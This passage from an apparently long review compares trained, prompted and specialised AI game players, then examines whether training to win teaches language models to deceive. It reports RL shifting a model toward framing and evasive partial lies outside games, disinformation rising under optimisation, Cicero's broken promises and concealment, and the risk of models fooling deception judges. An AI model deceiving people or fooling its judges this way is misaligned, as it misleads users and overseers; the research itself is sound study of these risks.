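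The overall score is the average of the three game ratings. GPT-5 was ahead in Colonel Blotto (46.0 to 44.5) and Codenames (30.4 to 29.9), so In2AI's lead came entirely from the prisoner's dilemma (39.5 to 34.9). If the published margins are standard deviations, the overall lead is 0.9 ± 1.2, which is too small to show which player was better. In2AI entered many versions of its model, and its overall score is that of the best version that played enough games.

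In the prisoner's dilemma, the software replaced every invalid decision with "cooperate", so a player that made formatting errors was easy to exploit. The records do not show these errors. In2AI's model may have negotiated better than its opponents, learned GPT-5's habits, or benefited from opponents' formatting errors.

The result shows that a small trained model can compete with a much larger prompted one in these games. It leaves open how GPT-5 would perform after the same training, and how Qwen3-8B would have performed with the best available scaffold.

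### The same model with and without training

Some teams also compared several versions of one model. RLGaming tested Qwen3-8B in Secret Mafia, where it won 21.7% of games with a basic prompt and 25.0% with a better one. Adding a memory of what each player had said and guesses about their roles lowered the win rate to 16.7%. Keeping the memory and fine-tuning the model on games played by gpt-oss-120b raised it to 45.0%.

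All four figures are consistent with 60 games per version. If each version did play 60 games, the drop after adding memory could easily be chance, but the gain from fine-tuning could not. Tungsten also found that adding memory made Qwen3-8B play worse. A small model may therefore need training before it can use a complicated scaffold, though RLGaming's training also gave the model examples from a stronger player.

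Scaffolds seem to help stronger models more. One team reported winning 15% of its Secret Mafia games with GPT-5-mini and minimal prompts, and 70% when one call to the model assessed the other players and a second chose what to do. The villagers' win rate rose the most, from 8% to 75%. These results come from the team's own tests, so they can't be compared with RLGaming's figures.

### Outlasting other players' errors

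The Secret Mafia rankings measure deception and deduction less well than they seem to, because the software eliminated any player who cast two invalid votes in a row and then continued the game. When it eliminated a villager this way, the mafia came closer to a majority without having to deceive anyone.

RLGaming's winning small model made an error in 4 of its 130 games, but at least one other player made an error in 129 of them. In 61 of those games, an opponent's error was serious enough to count as a forfeit. Across both divisions, about half of all Secret Mafia games were free of errors, so the problem was concentrated among the small models. Only seven small models qualified for the ranking, and each game needed six players, so the same unreliable models appeared often. One of the seven made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

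Games that ended early because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the expected 8–12. A model could therefore rank well by producing valid votes while others failed. *MINDGAMES* recommends treating a ranking as a measure of reliability when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the failed games typically end before the halfway point.

This problem was milder in Codenames, where an illegal clue ended 39% of games in the final stage. Colonel Blotto gives the cleanest comparison because only 8.5% of its games had errors.

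### Small networks with the same information

In *Alpha-Kitten*, Karthik Ragunath Ananda Kumar trained small networks to play the card game Exploding Kittens and tested them against two prompted language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. Each player starts with eight cards, and anyone who draws the single Exploding Kitten from the deck without holding a Defuse card loses. Both sides had the same information, because the language models received the networks' observations translated into text, along with the same list of legal moves.

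Most of the networks learned in two stages. Each first imitated several earlier players, including in positions it had reached itself, as in DAgger. It then played 1.25 million games against a league of fixed opponents and its own past copies, and was rewarded only for the result of each game.

Qwen won 10.5% of its games against the 20 best trained agents, and Gemma won 13.3%. Illegal moves can't explain these low win rates, because Qwen made none and Gemma made 21 in 135,319 decisions. Against a player that moved at random, Qwen won exactly half its games and Gemma won 66%, while the trained agents won 86–94%.

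Part of the difference in style is that the trained agents more often answered an Attack with another Attack, which is a strong move. An Attack card forces the opponent to take extra turns, each of which risks drawing the Exploding Kitten. A player who already owes turns can play another Attack to pass them all back and add two more. The trained agents used 31.9% of their Attacks this way, compared with 3.7% for Gemma and 0.6% for Qwen. Even the random player did it 5–7% of the time.

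The prompt stated this rule word for word, but the models may not have worked out how strong the move is. The rates also depend on how often a player owes turns while holding an Attack, but that probably isn't the main explanation, since the models made the move even less often against the trained agents (2.4% and 0.4%). An easy test would be to recommend the move in the prompt, given how much Duffy and colleagues changed a model's Diplomacy play by telling it to attack.

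Imitation may not have mattered much here. Two of the 20 agents started from random weights and learned only in the league, and the language models won 12.4% of games against them. The language models won between 7% and 15% against agents trained with the other recipes. Each recipe used only one random seed, and the recipes also differed in their opponents.

Alpha-Kitten compares players that have the same information but different amounts of practice, since the networks had played over a million games and the language models had played none. The networks were specialised and the language models were plainly prompted and of moderate size, so the comparison can't show whether a trained language model would beat a prompted one.

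### Training a model to use a solver

A language model can also learn to consult a specialised program. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this in Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker, and in limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. Their system, ToolPoker, works as follows:

1. The model imitates about 5,000 examples that contain a solver's move, written reasoning and the correct way to call the solver.
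2. RL then rewards it for choosing the solver's move, using the right format and calling the solver successfully.
3. During play, the model calls the solver, which returns a recommended move along with figures such as the chance of winning the hand. The model writes its reasoning and chooses a move.

The table gives average winnings in chips against four older poker programs. Each match was 100 games, with each of 50 deals played from both seats.

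| Player | Leduc | Limit Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | −73.0 | −121.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without a solver during play | −40.5 | −77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolPoker | +6.8 | +45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | −9.1 | −44.6 |
| o4-mini, prompted | −2.6 | −42.2 |

Training alone clearly helped the small model, but it still lost more than a prompted model ten times its size. Access to the solver made a larger difference. ToolPoker, which uses the solver, lost only 3 chips in one game and 5 in the other against each game's equilibrium-seeking program. A single hand of Leduc can move 14 chips, so those losses are too small to distinguish from zero.

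The comparison doesn't include a prompted model with the same solver. A capable model might need only instructions to call the solver and follow its advice, in which case most of the training would be unnecessary. But Dai and colleagues found that removing either imitation or RL made the 7-billion-parameter model play worse, so a model of that size seems to need both. Because the solver supplies the advice, ToolPoker's results measure how reliably a model follows a solver more than how well it plays poker. PokerSkill also relied heavily on a program outside the model.

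Training the model to play without a solver had two main parts, imitation and a reward for each move based on a solver's regrets. In Leduc, a version missing one of these parts lost an average of 72.6 chips against a wider set of opponents, while the untrained model lost 47.9. The paper's table and text differ on whether that version lacked imitation or was rewarded only for results.

### When a specialised network is the better choice

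If most of a player's strength comes from the solver, winning may not require a language model. Stratego is a good example. Each side secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, far too many for the search methods that worked in poker.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego entirely by self-play. One network arranges the pieces, another moves them, and a third predicts the opponent's hidden pieces so that the program can try out moves on likely boards before choosing.

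To keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies, training began with large updates and a strong penalty for departing from random play, and both were reduced over time. If the penalty fell too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost variety and often became easy to exploit.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program wouldn't adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars. It used 16 H100 processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train the guessing network, or about 3,100 processor-hours in total.

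Such cheap training depends on a very fast simulator. Ataraxos learned from 163 million games containing 208 billion steps. If a language model wrote only 100 tokens per step, at 10 cents per million tokens, generating the moves for that many steps would cost about $2 million, not counting the cost of training. The main run by He and colleagues used about one playthrough for every 3,000 games that Ataraxos played.

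Trained networks have also done well in games other than Stratego. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play an online strategy game in seven days on four GPUs, rewarding it only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In MindGames, one team trained a network with just 6.8 million parameters that won 78% of its Colonel Blotto games in the team's own tests.

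A specialised network is usually the better choice when the rules are fixed, a fast simulator exists and the only aim is to win. A language model is more useful when players have to persuade each other, when the rules change often, or when people want to ask about a move. Cicero combined a specialised network with a language model. Games with conversation are also harder to simulate usefully. A MindGames team called DeceptionNet combined a small policy network with a frozen language model for Secret Mafia, but self-play made the system worse, and the team entered the version that had learned only by imitation.

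### Why different measures give different rankings

Even a fair set of games doesn't always produce one clear winner, because win rate, Elo and exploitability measure different things. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 games, B beats C in 240 of 300, and A and C never meet. Researchers later train a separate opponent against each player, and each opponent finds the best response to its player.

| Player | Win rate | Elo, with B at 0 | Wins by the best response |
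|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +70 | 97% |
| B | 70% | 0 | 93% |
| C | 20% | −241 | 88% |

B has the highest win rate because it played most of its games against the weakest player. Elo accounts for opponents' strength and puts A first. C is the least exploitable, since the strongest possible opponent against it wins less often than the strongest possible opponents against A and B. C is still a weak player, so being less exploitable than a rival doesn't guarantee good results against ordinary opponents.

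When all pairs play the same number of games, Elo ranks players in the same order as win rate, but it can't represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In *Alpha-Kitten*, 15% of the possible groups of three among the top 20 agents formed such a cycle. One agent won 53.9% of its games and ranked second by Elo, but only ninth by number of opponents beaten, because it beat eight opponents by wide margins and lost narrowly to eleven.

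Results also depend on the opponents. The Alpha-Kitten agents that had to play at least 40% of their matchups against fixed opponents did best against the language models, which won 7.3% of games against them. But the same agents finished 16th, 17th and last when the 20 trained agents played each other.

A policy with zero exploitability can still lose individual games to much weaker players. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program that won nearly all its games against existing bots. Most of its few losses to one of them came when that bot gambled by attacking early with a high-ranking piece. The gamble usually failed, but even perfect equilibrium play might not prevent it from working sometimes, because equilibrium play guarantees only that such gambles don't benefit the opponent on average.

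### What each kind of player costs

| | Before the first game | During play | If the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised network | A fast simulator and self-play; about 3,100 H100-hours for Ataraxos | Little; Ataraxos averaged 1.3 seconds per move | No effect, but new rules usually require retraining |
| Trained language model | Data or rewards, then training; about 200 H100-hours for SPIRAL | Tokens, usually from a small model | Training has to be repeated, though the data and game software can be reused |
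| Prompted model with a scaffold | Time to write and test the advice or code | Tokens, often from a large model, including the added text | The scaffold still runs but needs testing and perhaps rewriting |

Prompted models cost little to set up but can be expensive to use. On Game Arena, the average cost was 7.94 cents per turn, or about $3.20 per game for a player that takes 40 turns. The cost varies a lot between games. The public text of a MindGames match came to about 3,600 tokens in Colonel Blotto and 17,000 in Secret Mafia, not counting the models' private reasoning.

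Training a player costs less than prompting one if the player will be used for enough games. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, SPIRAL's 200 processor-hours of training would cost $600. If the trained model cost 5 cents per game and an equally good prompted model cost $3, training would become cheaper after about 200 games. This estimate leaves out failed runs and researchers' time, which could easily cost more than the successful run. In2AI also paid for its model's practice games against GPT-5 and other commercial models.

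Expert hours are harder to compare because papers rarely report them. PokerSkill needed experienced players to write its library. CerebrAI tried about 25 versions of its Secret Mafia scaffold. RL needs no strategy guide, but someone has to design the rewards and build the simulator. ToolPoker also needed a working solver before training could begin.

Testing costs money too, particularly when new models appear every few weeks. A new entrant to Game Arena has to play every current model in each game. Once Plomecka and colleagues were more than 95% confident which of two models was better, they scheduled fewer games between them, saving about 62% of the games. Without a similar method, a team that changes its base model may spend more on checking whether its old scaffold still helps than on adapting it.

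## What training to win does to honesty

A win rate doesn't show how a player won. A model trained to win as both villager and werewolf practises deception as well as honesty, and the important question is whether it also deceives outside the game.

### Kinds of deception in one speech

Researchers often leave deception undefined. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition. At least five terms need separating:

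- A bluff is a misleading move or message that the rules allow. It need not be a statement at all, since a poker player can bluff just by betting.
- A false statement, or falsification, is something the speaker knows to be untrue.
- Concealment leaves out a relevant fact without saying anything false.
- Equivocation misleads through vague wording that is technically true.
- Framing is accusing a player whom the speaker knows to be innocent.

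Suppose Ben and Carla are werewolves, and Anna, a villager, has just accused Carla. Ben says, "I'm a villager. Anna was very quick to accuse Carla, and that looks suspicious to me."

Ben's first sentence is a false statement. Anna was quick to accuse Carla, but werewolves know who their partners are, so Ben knows Anna is innocent and is framing her. He also conceals that Carla is his partner. The rules of Werewolf allow all of this, so the whole speech is a bluff. A villager who said the same thing about Anna would have been making an honest mistake.

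Framing is close to lying, since Ben doesn't suspect Anna. But nobody can disprove what he says about his suspicions, whereas the Seer could expose his claim to be a villager as false.

### Why winning might teach dishonesty

The worry about training on such games rests on three premises:

- Some games reward players for misleading others.
- Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including deception.
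- The habit may carry over into ordinary use.

Diplomacy programs that don't use language models provide good evidence for the first premise. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let such programs agree on contracts about their next orders. When the contracts weren't binding, programs that broke them won almost three times as often as programs that kept them.

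That advantage depended on the victims not reacting. When most of the other programs retaliated, simple contract-breakers won less often than programs that always kept their word. A contract-breaker optimised against retaliating programs learned to break agreements very rarely and kept only a slight advantage. Hidden-role games also reward honesty in some roles. In He and colleagues' experiment, the share of the Seer's speeches that disclosed an inspection rose from 35% to 63% during RL.

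Evidence for the second premise comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), in which language models were optimised to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The 188.6% increase is relative to the starting rate, so it could mean a rise from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 10% to about 29%.

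A reward for winning doesn't strengthen every kind of deception, though. It discourages lies that get the speaker caught. It is also a noisy signal, as Zhang and colleagues found in hidden-role games, so it may have little effect on lies that rarely change the result.

Some evidence from outside games supports the third premise. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that including as little as 1% of misaligned examples in fine-tuning data was enough to make models behave dishonestly, and that models also became less honest after interactions with a small share of biased users. In a game, however, the prompt gives the model a role in which deception is allowed, so the model might learn to deceive only when it has such a role. To find out, researchers have to train a model on games and then test its honesty elsewhere.

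### More framing, fewer falsehoods

He and colleagues ran such a test on the Qwen3-4B model from their main run. They first measured how its speech changed within the games. The table shows the share of hidden players' speeches that contained each kind of deception. A white lie here is insincere agreement, praise, thanks or reassurance.

| Hidden players' speeches | No training | After SFT | 180 RL updates | 240 RL updates |
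|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Stating a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| White lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

He and colleagues conclude that the model came to prefer accusations that other players can't check against the record. The figures fit that conclusion, but the falsehood row leaves out Undercover, one of the three training games. After 180 updates, the hidden players in Undercover described the other side's secret word as their own in half of their speeches.

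Between 180 and 240 updates, framing kept rising even as the hidden side's win rate against Gemma fell from 74% to 64%. Training may have reinforced some of the framing because it often appeared in won games, whether or not it helped win them.

The test outside the games used AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. The assistant tells a partial lie when it conceals the problem or answers evasively.

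| 290 AI-LieDar dialogues | No training | After SFT | 180 RL updates | 240 RL updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| Partial lie | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| Outright falsification | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |

Fine-tuning on winners' turns made the model more truthful, even though some of those turns came from players in deceptive roles. Its replies became about half as long, and it mentioned the product's fault more often. RL then replaced many of the remaining outright lies with partial ones, but the share of truthful answers didn't change by more than chance could explain.

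Whether RL made the model more dishonest overall depends on how bad a partial lie is. Count an outright lie as 1 and a partial lie as $w$. The average dishonesty per dialogue was $0.466 + 0.272w$ after SFT and $0.308 + 0.453w$ after 240 RL updates. These are equal at

$$w = \frac{0.466 - 0.308}{0.453 - 0.272} = 0.87.$$

Dishonesty fell during RL if a partial lie is less than 87% as bad as an outright one, and rose if it is worse than that. Compared with the untrained model, dishonesty fell even if the two are equally bad. But a customer who gets an evasive answer about a faulty zip still buys the faulty product, and may find it harder to notice the problem.

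The shift from checkable lies to evasive ones appeared both inside and outside the games, which is some evidence that a style of deception carried over. But He and colleagues had no comparison model trained by RL on games without deceptive roles, so RL may have made the model more evasive for a reason unrelated to those roles. The model also took no action on about 4% of its turns in these dialogues after RL, compared with 0.1% before, and staying silent can conceal a fault but not deny it. The framing and AI-LieDar figures also come from a single training run.

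All of these measurements rely on language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the game speeches without knowing which version of the model had written them or who had won. The researchers dropped any label whose supporting quote didn't appear in the speech, then checked 40 labels themselves. They agreed with all 16 that concerned framing or white lies, but with so few labels, the true error rate could still be as high as about 17%. They report no such figure for known falsehoods. In AI-LieDar, GPT-6-Luna both played the human and judged the answers, so the percentages are useful only for comparing versions of the model being tested.

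### The role or the training?

A model may deceive simply because its prompt assigns it the role of a werewolf. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studied 1,100 text-based games of Among Us played by Llama 3.2 without training on the game. Another model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment. The rest were unclassifiable.

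So a model can be evasive in a game without having learned evasion from playing games. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the evasion may come from earlier safety training, which penalises overt falsehoods but can reward hedging and leaving things out. If so, the partial lies in AI-LieDar could also come partly from training that had nothing to do with games.

Deception didn't clearly help the impostors, since none of its three types predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which the paper interprets as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, and therefore more speech of every kind.

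The low rate of falsification is also uncertain. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 utterances, but a typical sample of that size would contain only about one false statement, which is too few to show whether Gemini detects lies.

Researchers can measure the effect of a role by giving the same model different roles. Llama made factual claims, including explanations and denials, in 1.7% of its utterances as an impostor and 0.5% as a crewmate. He and colleagues instead measured the effect of training by keeping the role fixed and changing the weights. When playing as a hidden player, their untrained model already framed innocent players in 17% of its speeches. The rate after training was 40%, so training can account for at most 23 percentage points of it.

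A player's role can also distort the search for verbal signs of lying, since werewolves may talk differently from villagers even when they tell the truth. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which studies model-written Werewolf speeches in Chinese, therefore restricts the roles it compares, adjusts for model and text length, and checks which signs remain.

### Cicero's promises

Cicero was a test of whether designers can make a strong player honest. Bakhtin and colleagues had the planner choose a single set of orders for the dialogue model to describe, to keep Cicero's messages consistent with its orders. In a test, their filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted those orders.

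They also tried to stop the dialogue model from learning to lie by leaving turns that looked deceptive out of the training data for the model that labelled messages with intents. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes the "lie score" they used to find those turns, which estimated how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" on the following turn. The labelling model therefore tended to treat messages as sincere. If a person had falsely promised support, it would probably label the message with an order to give support. The dialogue model still trained on the false promise, but as an example of how to express a sincere plan.

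Bakhtin and colleagues described the result as "largely honest and helpful", while acknowledging that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game records and disputed this. Their examples include:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England to defend it there. It then told Germany that they were ready to attack.
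- Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. It explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

One of Cicero's developers, Mike Lewis, said that it would never intentionally backstab an ally but that it sometimes changed its mind. Such changes were possible in principle, because Cicero kept recalculating its plan as it negotiated. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, since Cicero had planned the betrayal before making the promise. A later essay, *we need to talk about cicero*, concedes that the plan might have changed between each message and the next, but calls that reading absurd.

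Cicero's stored plan from when it wrote to England would show whether the promise matched its intended orders. The sequence of messages alone can't show this. If the promise didn't match, the dialogue model had contradicted the plan and the filter had missed it, as it did with about a third of such messages in the test.

Promises about later turns had a deeper problem, because the planner chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people filled in the rest. A promise of lasting peace therefore didn't reflect any decision by the planner. The planner also didn't account for how breaking the promise would affect the relationship later.

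The essay distinguishes deception from abandoning a sincere plan by comparing two people looking for a flat with a friend. One lets the friend believe they will live together after already signing for another flat. The other means to move in, then gets a job in another town. Only the first has lied, but the second would also deceive the friend by saying nothing while the friend still relied on the agreement.

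Published definitions differ on whether a sincere promise that is later broken counts as deception. Park and colleagues count any systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whatever the system intends. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, further require that the listener's belief differs from the speaker's and that acting on it could benefit the speaker. Under their definition, a sincere promise isn't deceptive when it is made, but leaving the listener misinformed after the plan changes could count as sustained deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it affects what the listener believes and does.

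On the most reasonable reading, abandoning a plan isn't lying, but hiding the change is concealment. Cicero's design encouraged such concealment, because one of its filters could stop it from warning the victim of an attack.

The critics' examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. In the later games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, software detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the detected cases were real, and the software couldn't detect a broken alliance unless it involved a specific order. So Cicero probably broke fewer promises about orders than people did, but we can learn little from these figures about the longer-term promises that its design handled worst.

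Human players nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying, because the players correctly identified only five lies in messages between people.

Cicero also provides little evidence that reward teaches language models to lie, because reward never changed the dialogue model's weights. The story about a girlfriend needed no strategy and probably came from imitating human chat. The broken agreements show that checking each message against the current plan isn't enough to make promises reliable.

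### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to train on cooperative games, where nobody gains by deceiving a teammate. Researchers have trained models on Hanabi, but the studies by Yuan and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues measured play and reasoning, not honesty. Cooperative games also give a model no practice in telling the truth when lying would benefit it.

Another option, which He and colleagues didn't try, is to train a model only on the majority side of hidden-role games. Their results suggest that this would lose little general skill, because the hidden side's gains disappeared against an unfamiliar opponent. It would also provide the comparison their AI-LieDar results lack. If a model that had never practised deception still shifted towards partial lies, the deceptive roles couldn't be the cause.

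*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) trained a model with PPO on whole conversations, rewarding it for completing its task and penalizing it for deceiving the listener. A language model judged the deception, so there is the usual risk that the trained model learns to fool the judge.

A penalty aimed only at false statements could encourage other kinds of deception. Suppose a werewolf wins 50% of games when it lies about its role, 45% when it frames someone and 10% when it plays honestly. If a win is worth 1 and the penalty for lying is 0.2, the expected reward is 0.30 for lying and 0.45 for framing, so the model learns to frame. Penalising both equally makes honesty the best strategy only if the penalty exceeds 0.40, and the model then plays the werewolf badly. It may be better to allow bluffing in the game and penalise deception in ordinary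 conversations.

Other players can also impose the penalty, as in Kramár and colleagues' experiment. Retaliation made breaking contracts much less profitable, but it hurt the players who retaliated, which gave them some incentive to stop. It also relied on clear contracts, which are much easier to enforce than a vague promise of friendship.

Honesty tests outside the game, such as AI-LieDar, can help researchers decide which version of a model to release, though they can't make it more honest by themselves. These tests should report partial lies separately, because a test that counted only outright falsehoods would have shown steady improvement throughout He and colleagues' training. Starace and colleagues propose safeguards that become stricter as deception research becomes more dangerous. At the two highest of their four risk levels, researchers would have to develop detection methods alongside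 deceptive abilities. Starace and colleagues have applied this scheme to eight case studies, but it isn't an established standard.

Park and colleagues also recommend laws that require AI systems to identify themselves. Cicero's developers had kept its identity secret partly because they expected people to treat a program differently. People did treat Cicero differently in the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, where players knew that programs were taking part. They marked about 5% of their own messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.
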